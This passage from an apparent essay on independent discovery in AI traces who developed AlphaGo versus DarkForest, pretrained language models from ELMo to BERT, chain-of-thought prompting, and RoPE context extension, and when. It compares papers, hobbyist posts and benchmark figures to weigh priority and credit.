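The value network's estimate and the playout result both run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a win, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is 0.5, an estimate of 0.2 and a won playout give 0.6. The value network made the search shallower because the program could judge a position without relying entirely on a random-looking playout.

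The third step was scale. In October 2015 the largest version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

### The same idea at different strengths

In the announcement *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's chief executive described the program as combining "an advanced tree search with deep neural networks" (Hassabis, 2016). At that level of description, Facebook's program was the same. In a post quoted by Reactor, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as combining a search-based approach with a pattern-matching system.

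| | DarkForest, November 2015 | AlphaGo, October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted | About 57% | 57.0% |
| Games won against Pachi without search | 73.7% | 85% |
| Value network | Proposed as future work | Yes |
| Training by self-play | Proposed only in outline | Yes |
| Hardware for play | One machine | Up to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors |
| Against leading commercial programs | Far weaker, by its authors' account | Won almost every game |

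The move predictors were about equally accurate. Hassabis wrote that the record before AlphaGo was 44 per cent, Clark and Storkey's figure. But Maddison and colleagues had since reached 55 per cent, and Tian and Zhu 57 per cent. The Pachi results are also fairly close, although they may come from different settings. Most of AlphaGo's advantage must therefore have come from what DeepMind built around its move predictor.

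Hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's lead over other programs. The version that ran on a single computer lost one of 500 games against them. A larger version beat this one 77 per cent of the time, a much smaller gap than the one between AlphaGo and other programs. The value network and self-play are therefore the likelier causes, but their effects are hard to separate because the value network learned from self-play games.

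In their November 2015 paper, Facebook's Tian and Zhu suggested training two models together, one to predict the next move and the other to evaluate the board, and cited a published family of algorithms for doing so. They wrote this before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Facebook therefore already had the idea of a value network, but only DeepMind had a working one. Listing "neural networks combined with tree search" as a multiple discovery would credit both companies but leave out this difference, which decided the games.

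### Three and a half months of silence

The order in which the public heard about the two programs was also misleading. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed AlphaGo's first match against a professional, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. According to Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, three times European champion, in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. They played five formal games in the mornings and five faster ones in the afternoons, and the published score of 5–0 covers only the formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the game records, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it was ready for the world's best. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the top players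 of the previous decade, 4–1.

DeepMind held back the news until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper by David Silver and colleagues. DeepMind therefore had the capability in house (the internal date) at least three and a half months before the public first saw it (the release date). Facebook's paper came out about six weeks after the match and ten weeks before the announcement, and an outsider could easily have thought then that Facebook was ahead. Kierulf, who had developed a Go program of his own, discussed the Facebook paper in some detail on 25 November in *Go at Facebook* (2015), but he had only a hint from Hassabis about a coming surprise from DeepMind.

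The January announcements came even closer together. In *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*, Guarino writes that Zuckerberg posted about Facebook's progress shortly before midnight Pacific time on 26 January, about twelve hours before Google's news. *No Go*, a Guardian column by HAL 90210 (2016), puts the gap at ten hours and says that the paper Zuckerberg linked to was an update of the one from November. The updated paper reported third place in a competition between Go programs. Guarino believed that Zuckerberg probably knew what Google was about to announce, and Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* called the timing suspicious, but neither had proof. If they were right, the announcements fell so close together because one company was reacting to the other's publicity. The interval then doesn't show when either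 company made its discoveries, or how far ahead Google was, since AlphaGo stayed unmatched for far longer than twelve hours.

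## Pretrained language models, 2018

Between October 2017 and October 2018, four groups released systems that first learned from unlabelled text and were then adapted to particular language tasks. ELMo came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory; ULMFiT from fast.ai, a small research and teaching group; GPT from OpenAI; and BERT from Google. The groups published their methods and cited earlier work in detail, so readers can trace fairly well what each took from the others.

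All four were trying to get around a shortage of labelled examples. To learn to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a network needs reviews that people have already sorted, and these cost money. If it trains on nothing else, it must also learn what words mean and how sentences fit together from those reviews. Pretraining moves most of that learning to ordinary text, which is almost free because the next word serves as the answer. The network then needs far fewer labelled examples.

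Researchers in computer vision were already taking networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuning them for other tasks. Language researchers mostly pretrained only the first layer, a table that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, or vector. The word "bank" therefore had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a financial institution.

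### Ancestors, 2015 to 2017

Two Google researchers, Dai and Le (2015), used most of GPT's method three years earlier in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its running memory keeps, on unlabelled text. One version predicted the next word. Another, an autoencoder, compressed a whole text into a list of numbers and tried to reproduce the text from them. They then used the resulting weights to initialise a classifier and trained all of them further on labelled examples. On IMDb, a standard collection of film reviews, the autoencoder version cut the error rate from 13.5 to 7.24 per cent. But they pretrained on text from the task itself or close to it, such as 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, and not on general text.

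In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le applied the idea to networks that turn one text into another, such as translation systems. They trained two language models, then used the weights of one to initialize the half of the network that processes the input text and the weights of the other to initialize the half that generates the output.

In *Learned in Translation* (2017), McCann, Bradbury and colleagues at Salesforce trained an LSTM to translate, then kept the half that reads the source sentence. It gave each word a vector that depended on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" could have different vectors in different sentences. They called these context vectors CoVe and fed them into a separate network for each task. The transformer, which also began as a design for translation, later became the basis of GPT and BERT.

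### ELMo and ULMFiT

ELMo was the first of the four to appear as a paper. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which describes ELMo, appeared on a conference reviewing site on 27 October 2017. On the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, ULMFiT came first, in January 2018, and ELMo followed on 15 February.

ELMo consists of two LSTM language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. ELMo combines the internal states of both into a vector for each word. The pretrained weights stay frozen, while a separate network designed for the task receives the vectors as extra input and learns how much to use each layer of the language models. Adding ELMo improved on the best known results in six tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows logically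 from another. The anonymous conference version already reported error reductions of up to 20 per cent and better results than CoVe wherever a direct comparison was possible.

ULMFiT has no separate network for each task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the language model itself, in three steps:

1. They trained a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
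2. They continued the same training on unlabelled text from the task, such as film reviews.
3. They added two small layers that output a label, and trained the whole network on labelled examples.

The third step is delicate, because a network can quickly lose what it learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder therefore trained only the last layer at first and released the others one at a time. They also made the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, change more slowly. If ηˡ is the learning rate of layer l, meaning the size of each adjustment to its weights, then

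ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6.

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the two layers below it have rates of about 0.0038 and 0.0015. The final results came from averaging the predictions of this model and a second one trained to read backwards.

ULMFiT had an error rate of 4.6 per cent on IMDb, compared with 5.9 for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison and 8.2 for CoVe. Dai and Le's 2015 result of 7.24 per cent was also better than CoVe's from 2017. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews.

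### GPT and BERT

In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, and trained it to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long continuous passages. The collection used to train ELMo was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled.

To adapt GPT to a task, they added one output layer and trained the whole network, maximising

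log P(label | text) + λ × log P(text),

where the second term is the original next-token objective and λ was 0.5. They rewrote each task as a single run of text so that the same network could handle it. For a multiple-choice question, for instance, they joined the passage and question to each possible answer in turn and compared the scores. GPT set records on 9 of 12 tasks. When it had to choose the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5 per cent, up from 77.6. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 72.8, and the previous best was 68.9. Without pretraining, its average on eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Dropping the second term during fine-tuning raised the average slightly, to 75.0, so that addition wasn't essential.

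A model that predicts the next token can use only the tokens to its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) wanted a transformer that used both sides at once, but then each word could indirectly "see itself" and the prediction would be trivial. In *BERT*, they hid some words and trained the network to recover them. For example, BERT might have to predict "hairy" from "my dog is ___".

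BERT's training program picks 15 per cent of tokens for prediction. Because real tasks never contain the blank symbol used in training, the program replaces only 80 per cent of these tokens with it, replaces 10 per cent with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. It adapts to a task much as GPT does, with one new output layer and further training of all the weights. The larger version, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions from Wikipedia passages, a group of seven BERT models scored 93.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 91.2 for people.

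### How much the differences mattered

| | ELMo | ULMFiT | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | October 2017 | January 2018 | June 2018 | October 2018 |
| Network | LSTM | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer |
| Prediction | Next and previous word | Next word, plus a separate backward model | Next token | Hidden tokens, and whether two passages belong together |
| General text | About a billion words | 103 million words | 800 million words | 3.3 billion words |
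| Pretrained weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned |

The headline scores can't be used to rank all four systems, because ULMFiT and GPT reported results on entirely different tests. Experiments that change one part at a time are more useful. When Radford and colleagues replaced their transformer with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points. But the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so having fewer layers may explain part of the drop.

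Freezing the weights lowered the score surprisingly little in the one comparison that Devlin and colleagues made. On a test of finding names in text, the smaller BERT scored 96.4 with fine-tuning and 96.1 when they froze it and passed the outputs of its top four layers to another network. Fine-tuning had a larger practical advantage, since one design could serve many tasks.

Masked prediction improved results much more on some tasks than on others. Devlin and colleagues compared the smaller BERT with a left-to-right version trained on the same data, both without the passage-matching task. On SQuAD, the masked version scored 87.9 and the left-to-right version 77.8. Adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right version raised its score to 84.9. On MultiNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, the masked version scored 83.9 and the left-to-right version 82.1.

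These experiments also help to separate the effect of Google's idea from that of its larger training set. Google trained BERT on four times as much text as was used for GPT, yet BERT's left-to-right version scored 82.1 on MultiNLI, the same as GPT. The two scores come from different portions of the benchmark, but they suggest that the extra text alone did little to improve a model of GPT's size.

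### What each group knew

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai seems to have found the central idea of ULMFiT without knowing about Dai and Le. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of Finetuning*, he recalled that he tried fine-tuning a language model because he had done the same in computer vision. He had also wondered for nearly 30 years whether a machine that took in enough text could appear intelligent. He called it "a bit embarrassing" that he hadn't realised Google had already fine-tuned a language model. By the May 2018 revision of their paper, he and Ruder knew Dai and Le's work and criticised it for needing millions of documents from the task's own field.

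ELMo and ULMFiT were probably developed independently, although they built on much of the same published work. Peters and several co-authors had published a forerunner of ELMo in 2017, and ELMo's October submission came out before the ULMFiT paper. Howard thought that the first ULMFiT example was "quite a few months" older than ELMo. If he was counting from ELMo's February preprint, the example could date from late 2017, but if he meant the October submission, it would date from the middle of that year or earlier. It is therefore unclear from the papers alone who had a working system first.

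GPT was a quick extension of published work. Howard says he heard Alec Radford of OpenAI tell a journalist that he hadn't tried pretraining on a large general collection of text because he was fairly sure it wouldn't work. In his account, Radford then read the ULMFiT paper, tried the method on a larger scale and got better results. Howard has an interest in this story and told it years later on a podcast, but the host also read out Radford's 2018 Twitter announcement, which named CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations. OpenAI also wrote at the time that GPT built on Dai and Le's approach and extended ULMFiT. Radford had also influenced Howard and Ruder, who cited a 2017 paper of his as evidence that language models learn to recognise sentiment.

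The BERT paper was equally open about its debt to GPT. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT, and wrote that they had deliberately made many design decisions to keep it "as close to GPT as possible" for a fair comparison. Kenton Lee co-wrote both the ELMo and BERT papers, so Google also had direct experience of ELMo. Pretraining BERT took four days, which left plenty of time between June and October to read the GPT paper and build a variant. Google may still have begun work on masked prediction before June, as the BERT paper gives no starting date. The paper traces masked prediction to a fill-in-the-blank reading test from 1953.

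Whether ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT and BERT count as one discovery depends on how the discovery is defined. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder grouped the first three together because all of them pretrained more than the first layer. By that definition, ELMo and ULMFiT are a fair case of independent discovery. If the discovery is pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning all of it, ELMo doesn't count, because its weights stay frozen. The best independent pair is then Dai and Le in 2015 and Howard two or three years later, and GPT and BERT are follow-ups.

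### Why the cluster came in 2018

Merton's claim that discoveries come when their prerequisites are in place partly fits these events. The transformer was new, and GPT and BERT were both trained on the same collection of books. GLUE had come out shortly before GPT, and its public leaderboard let teams see whether a change had helped. ULMFiT also relied on recent work by the researcher Stephen Merity and his colleagues, who had published the LSTM design it used and the collection of Wikipedia articles it was trained on.

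But the transformer can't explain how the cluster began, since ELMo and ULMFiT both used LSTMs, as Dai and Le had in 2015. Dai and Le's paper had been available for more than two years before anyone made the approach work with general text. The obstacle was partly technical. Howard and Ruder blamed the delay on researchers not knowing how to fine-tune a language model without overfitting a small dataset or erasing what the model had learned.

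The other part was disbelief that the method would work. An earlier study had found that fine-tuning failed between unrelated language tasks, and Howard said every language researcher he asked told him his plan wouldn't work. Merity also doubted it. ULMFiT showed that it could work and came with a published method and free code, and GPT followed within five months. That interval shows how fast a capable team could build on a public success, but it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would have needed alone, because by Howard's account Radford had already dismissed the idea.

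## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, 2020 to 2022

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, a way to get such steps without retraining the model, in January 2022. Hobbyists had been doing much the same thing with GPT-3 since July 2020. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could do many new tasks without fine-tuning. Users described the task or gave a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues, so anyone with access could look for better methods by trying different prompts.

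### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is. At two operations per parameter, GPT-3 does about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If it must answer immediately, it has one pass through its layers to find the first digit of a numerical answer, whereas writing 50 tokens of working first gives it 50 more passes.

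Take 4,567 + 5,433, which makes 10,000. If the second number were 5,432, the total would be 9,999. A model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit depends on carries that start at the far right. It has to work out the whole chain of carries internally before it writes anything. With steps, it can write:

1. 7 + 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
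3. 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
5. The last carry goes in front, so the answer is 10,000.

Each line of the scratchpad requires only a sum of two digits and a carry, and the model can read the carry from the line above. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues gave essentially this explanation in *Show Your Work* (2021), and added that writing each intermediate result as a definite symbol should stop small errors from building up.

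### Worked solutions and hobbyists, 2017 to 2021

The idea of training a network to write its reasoning before its answer is older than GPT-3. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. A third came from sources such as practice questions for graduate-school entrance exams, and online workers wrote the rest. The network generated a program from 22 operations, such as addition and square root, and running the program produced the text of the solution. The network then chose an answer. For example, to find the chance of drawing two kings from a pack of cards, a solution counts 1,326 possible pairs and 6 pairs of kings, and arrives at 1/221. The system doubled the baseline's accuracy, but it required a purpose-built network and many worked examples, and it couldn't learn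 the task at all without the written solutions.

GPT-3 was bad at multi-step arithmetic when users asked only for the answer, but in July 2020 hobbyists found that it did better if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Some of them used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on it. Zachary Robertson described one such dialogue in a forum post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted similar experiments, including some in which GPT-3 checked possible answers one by one. In the comments on the forum post, someone who appears to be Robertson wrote that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that he had almost quit several times.

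In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell discussed these experiments in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* and credited both hobbyists by name. They argued that GPT-3 has trouble predicting text when a person would do a lot of "silent reasoning" between one word and the next, and that a prompt could partly get around this by making the model break the problem into parts before reaching a verdict. One of their prompts was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but they did not measure how much it helped. They also argued that a good instruction can replace solved examples, but they had the time and money to test this on only one task, translation from French to English.

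### Three papers in six months

In November 2021 Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out intermediate steps in a format they called a scratchpad. For addition, they trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with scratchpads could do these sums and had some success with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in their training data. Models trained on the answers alone failed even at the largest size.

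Nye and colleagues tested whether the scratchpad models did better only because their training examples contained more information. They took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the models apparently had to write out the steps when answering.

Writing out intermediate steps did not help in every experiment. When the researchers had only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that predicted a program's output directly solved 10.3 per cent of test tasks, while one that first traced the program line by line solved 5.1 per cent. After they added 17,000 model-generated programs to the training data, the tracing model solved 17.3 per cent and the direct model solved 5.1 per cent.

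"Show Your Work" also tested worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Four examples raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. This was very close to chain-of-thought prompting, although the steps were formulas and program traces rather than ordinary sentences.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped fine-tuning and wrote the steps in ordinary sentences. For most arithmetic tests, they prompted the models with the same eight solved problems. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, which is 6 more, so he has 11. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised GPT-3's score from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent and that of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. The previous record was 55 per cent, from a fine-tuned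 GPT-3 with a second model that checked its answers. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, as Google did not announce PaLM until April 2022.

Chain-of-thought prompting made small models less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

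The researchers also tested whether extra tokens alone were enough. LaMDA, an older Google model, scored 6.5 per cent without reasoning steps and 14.3 per cent with them. It scored 6.4 per cent when its prompt examples had rows of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1 per cent when the reasoning came after the answer. The model therefore needs useful intermediate results to read back, not just extra computation. The dots are a slightly unfair test, though, because LaMDA wasn't trained to use them.

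In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples too, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, let the model continue, then used a second prompt to extract the final result. GPT-3 improved from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems. On GSM8K it improved from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent, a gain of 30 points, compared with 31 from Wei's eight examples on the same version of GPT-3. Adding the sentence did not improve scores on common-sense questions.

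| | Scratchpads | Chain-of-thought prompting | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | November 2021 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
| How the model learns to write steps | Mainly fine-tuning on worked examples | A few worked examples in the prompt | One sentence in the prompt |
| Form of the steps | Column addition, formulas, program traces | Ordinary sentences | Ordinary sentences |
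| Example of the gain | Polynomials, 8-billion-parameter model: 31.8 to 50.7% | GSM8K, GPT-3: 15.6 to 46.9% | GSM8K, GPT-3: 10.4 to 40.7% |

Examples still gave the best results, but only when they suited the task. GPT-3 scored 93.0 per cent on MultiArith when given eight arithmetic examples, but only 27.0 per cent when the examples came from a common-sense quiz. The bare sentence works unchanged on any question.

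### Who knew what

The best case for independent discovery is the fine-tuning work of autumn 2021. In September, Gabriel Recchia published a paper on fine-tuning a language model to do modulo arithmetic (finding remainders) in longhand. In October, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its worked solutions. Nye and colleagues followed in November, citing neither of these, nor the papers by Ling and by Reynolds and McDonell. They drew mainly on separate research on getting networks to execute programs and to spend more computation on harder inputs. Missing citations are weak evidence, since a researcher can see a result on social media and never cite it, but the different starting point makes it more likely that Nye and colleagues found the idea themselves. OpenAI's work is easier to trace to earlier research, because Wei and colleagues describe it as an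 extension of Ling's.

Wei's paper was not independent of Nye's. Both came largely from the Google Brain team, and Maarten Bosma was an author of both. Wei and colleagues also cited the scratchpad paper and thanked four of its other authors for discussions. Nye and colleagues had already put worked examples in a prompt. Wei's team wrote the steps in everyday language and tried them on many kinds of problem. They may have started this work before the scratchpad paper came out, as neither paper gives a start date, but two papers by colleagues at one company should not count as two developers arriving at the same technique.

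Kojima's paper was a direct follow-up to Wei's. Most of its authors were at the University of Tokyo, but one worked at Google Brain, and they thanked two members of Wei's team for discussions and help with running PaLM. They also acknowledged that Reynolds and McDonell had used a similar sentence. It is unclear whether Kojima and colleagues knew of that sentence before they chose their own.

### What the hobbyists' priority shows

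Many of the people who could use a large model must have discovered step-by-step prompting independently. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020, and by the end of July hobbyists had working prompts, which they wrote without a training run or inside knowledge. The timing fits Merton's view of discovery, because step-by-step prompts do little for small models, and GPT-3 was the first very large one that many outsiders could try. A developer that sells access to its model could hardly keep such an idea secret, because its customers would soon find it.

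But few researchers acted on the discovery. The scratchpad paper appeared about 16 months after the hobbyists' posts, and Wei's paper about 18 months after them. A company that had taken the posts seriously in 2020 could have gained more than a year on rivals that waited for the papers. A rediscovery rate estimated from papers alone would therefore be too low for the idea, though it might be a good measure of how quickly established laboratories saw its value.

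The delay is easier to understand given that users were trading many tricks in 2020 and it was hard to tell which would matter. Under Don Patinkin's rule, people get credit only for the central message of a work. This would probably exclude Reynolds and McDonell, who presented step-by-step prompts as one technique among several. It would be harder to exclude Robertson, whose post was about using such prompts to improve GPT-3's mathematics.

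### Why the papers got the credit

The posts showed that step-by-step dialogues could work, but not how often. Users chose which conversations to share, and a person who guides a model through a problem may supply part of the solution. Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on the same public problem sets, and three team members wrote separate sets of reasoning examples to check that the gain did not depend on one person's style. Such testing was expensive. Even at Google, the team ran its control experiments on LaMDA because it had only limited access to GPT-3 and PaLM.

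Kojima and colleagues later provided the measurement that Reynolds and McDonell lacked. They tested 16 sentences on MultiArith, and the one about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for "Abrakadabra!" The GPT-3 of early 2021 was an older version and might have done less well, but a similar test would have made the 2021 paper much harder to overlook.

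The papers also named the method and printed prompts that anyone could copy, so it spread quickly. In March 2022 another Google paper improved on the method by sampling many chains of thought and taking the most common answer, which raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to 74.4 per cent. Developers later trained models to produce chains of thought, and Nye and colleagues had already suggested using reinforcement learning for this.

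Academic surveys then assigned credit, mostly by citing other papers. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Wei and colleagues with proposing chain-of-thought prompting and mentions scratchpads as an earlier attempt. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also traces the method to Wei's paper, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Nye and colleagues with scratchpads. The hobbyists were recognized later. A late comment under Robertson's post links to an April 2026 article in *The Atlantic* that covered his experiment, nearly six years after it took place.

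## Context extension by rotary position scaling, 2023

In late June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and four researchers at Meta published the same small change to language models within days of each other. The change lets a model process texts several times longer than any it was trained on.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account. LLaMA, a family of Meta models whose weights hobbyists had been able to download since early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which was too short for long documents and conversations. Training a new model with a longer window was expensive, and fine-tuning an existing one on longer texts hardly worked. Meta's paper *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning increased the distance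 over which LLaMA could retrieve information by only 512 tokens, from 2,048 to 2,560.

### How rotary embeddings mark position

To decide how much to draw on an earlier token, a transformer compares two vectors, the current token's query and the earlier token's key, and the result is an attention score. These vectors don't by themselves record where a token stands in the text. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds this information by rotation. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair (x, y) as a point on a plane. For the token at position m, it turns the point through an angle mθ:

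x′ = x cos(mθ) − y sin(mθ)

y′ = x sin(mθ) + y cos(mθ)

Each pair turns at its own speed, like the hands of a clock. If the vectors have d entries, pair j (counting from 0 to d/2 − 1) turns by

θⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

radians per token, where b, the base, is normally 10,000. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, d is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest turns 57 degrees per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. Moving two tokens along the text together turns both by the same extra angle, so position affects their score only through the distance between them.

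A model still struggles with texts longer than those it was trained on, because long distances between tokens produce angles that did not occur in training. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 13.5 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle. Two tokens 6,000 places apart differ by 40 degrees in the slowest pair, which is outside the range covered in training.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the danger by fitting a sum of such rotating terms to random points between about −1 and 1. The curve's values stayed small over the first 2,048 positions but exceeded 8,000 at later ones. A few scores that large can outweigh those of every other token. LLaMA's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, was 7.2 within its window and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens.

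### Linear interpolation

Kaiokendev and Meta both solved this by squeezing the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window and L′ the longer one, the model treats position m as

m × L / L′.

Extending the context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means dividing every position by 4, so position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. Rotation works just as well for fractions as for whole numbers. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on.

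Chen and colleagues also proved that the scores at these fractional positions can't go far wrong. Let hⱼ measure how strongly pair j contributes to the score. Between two neighbouring whole positions, the score can stray from a straight line joining its two known values by at most

d × max|hⱼ| / (32 ln b) ≈ d × max|hⱼ| / 295.

The corresponding limit for positions outside the trained range was at least 2d × max|hⱼ|, about 600 times larger. Both limits are worst cases, and Chen and colleagues thought the second might be too loose, so the ratio doesn't mean interpolation is 600 times more accurate.

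The experiments are more convincing. With positions rescaled for 8,192 tokens and no fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.1 on long books. This fell to 7.12 after 200 steps of fine-tuning and to 6.95 after 1,000, which was better than the original model's perplexity within its own window. After 200 steps, models extended to as many as 32,768 tokens could also find a five-digit number hidden anywhere in pages of filler, although a success rate of only 20 per cent was enough to pass the test. The extended models did worse on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.2 per cent with a window of 8,192 tokens and to 64.7 per cent with 32,768.

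### Two discoveries in June

Kaiokendev arrived at linear interpolation while working on SuperHOT, a set of add-on weights for LLaMA. He first tried assigning positions at random and shifting them along during training, but neither helped. A talk by the researcher Ofir Press then led him to suspect that the model had memorised particular positions instead of learning distances. To test this, he restarted the position count from zero after 2,048, and the output stayed coherent beyond 3,000 tokens. Giving several neighbouring tokens the same position worked better, which led him to multiply every position by a quarter. He chose that fraction because OpenAI kept quadrupling its context windows.

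Kaiokendev had published his method by 25 June. Meta's paper was public by 27 June, when he learned of it. Chen and colleagues write that they heard of his post "right before our release", and call it concurrent work. One of them, Yuandong Tian, had co-written Facebook's DarkForest paper eight years earlier.

The two discoveries were very probably independent. Kaiokendev found the method by trial and error, whereas Chen and colleagues analysed the attention score mathematically and compared their method with a 2021 technique for adapting image networks to higher resolutions. They also tested four sizes of LLaMA, which suggests that they started early, but the training runs were too short to prove it. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, estimated that one of Meta's extended models took 640 GPU-hours to train, or five hours on the 128 processors Meta used. A large company could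 therefore have repeated the hobbyist's result in days. But Chen and colleagues' paper also contains a proof and comparison runs ten times as long, and imitators would have had little reason to point readers to the original, as Chen and colleagues did.

The evidence for this case is unusually good for an AI technique, because the posts, code and paper are all dated and the company's researchers themselves named the hobbyist. Both parties started from the same model, the same position embedding and much of the same literature. On the scale of independence, this case is therefore shared published ancestry, with very little left for each party to discover.

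Kaiokendev also received credit much sooner than the GPT-3 hobbyists of 2020. In *Work on a paper*, emozilla, another hobbyist, invited him to co-write a paper on the method and promised not to publish without him as an author. In January 2024, *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* cited both kaiokendev and Chen for position interpolation.

### Changing the base

Linear interpolation slows the rotation of every pair equally, including the fast pairs that distinguish neighbouring tokens. After a fourfold extension, adjacent tokens differ by 14 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57. A user called bloc97 proposed a remedy on Reddit in *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The theory implies that networks have trouble with fine detail when their inputs vary only slowly.

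Bloc97 wanted the slowest pair to slow down by the full extension factor, s, and the fastest not to slow down at all. Changing the base achieves both. The fastest pair has j = 0, so it turns by b⁰ = 1 radian whatever the base. For the slowest, j is d/2 − 1, and it turns by b^(−(d−2)/d). The new base b′ must make that s times smaller:

b′^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s.

Inverting both sides and raising them to the power d/(d−2) gives

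b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2)).

With b = 10,000, s = 4 and d = 128, the new base is about 40,900. The pairs in between slow down by factors that rise smoothly from 1 to 4.

| Degrees turned per token | Fastest pair | Middle pair (j = 32) | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 | 0.57 | 0.0066 |
| Linear interpolation, s = 4 | 14.3 | 0.14 | 0.0017 |
| Changed base, s = 4 | 57.3 | 0.28 | 0.0017 |

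The change of base therefore preserves information about local word order, which linear interpolation blurs. Bloc97 reported that LLaMA could process 4,096 tokens this way without fine-tuning and with little loss of quality. The change took three lines of code, and bloc97 had derived the formula "during lunch". Bloc97 credited SuperHOT as the inspiration and discussed Meta's paper in the post, so this was not an independent discovery. The post also misinterpreted Meta's factor of 600 as a limit on how far the context window can be extended.

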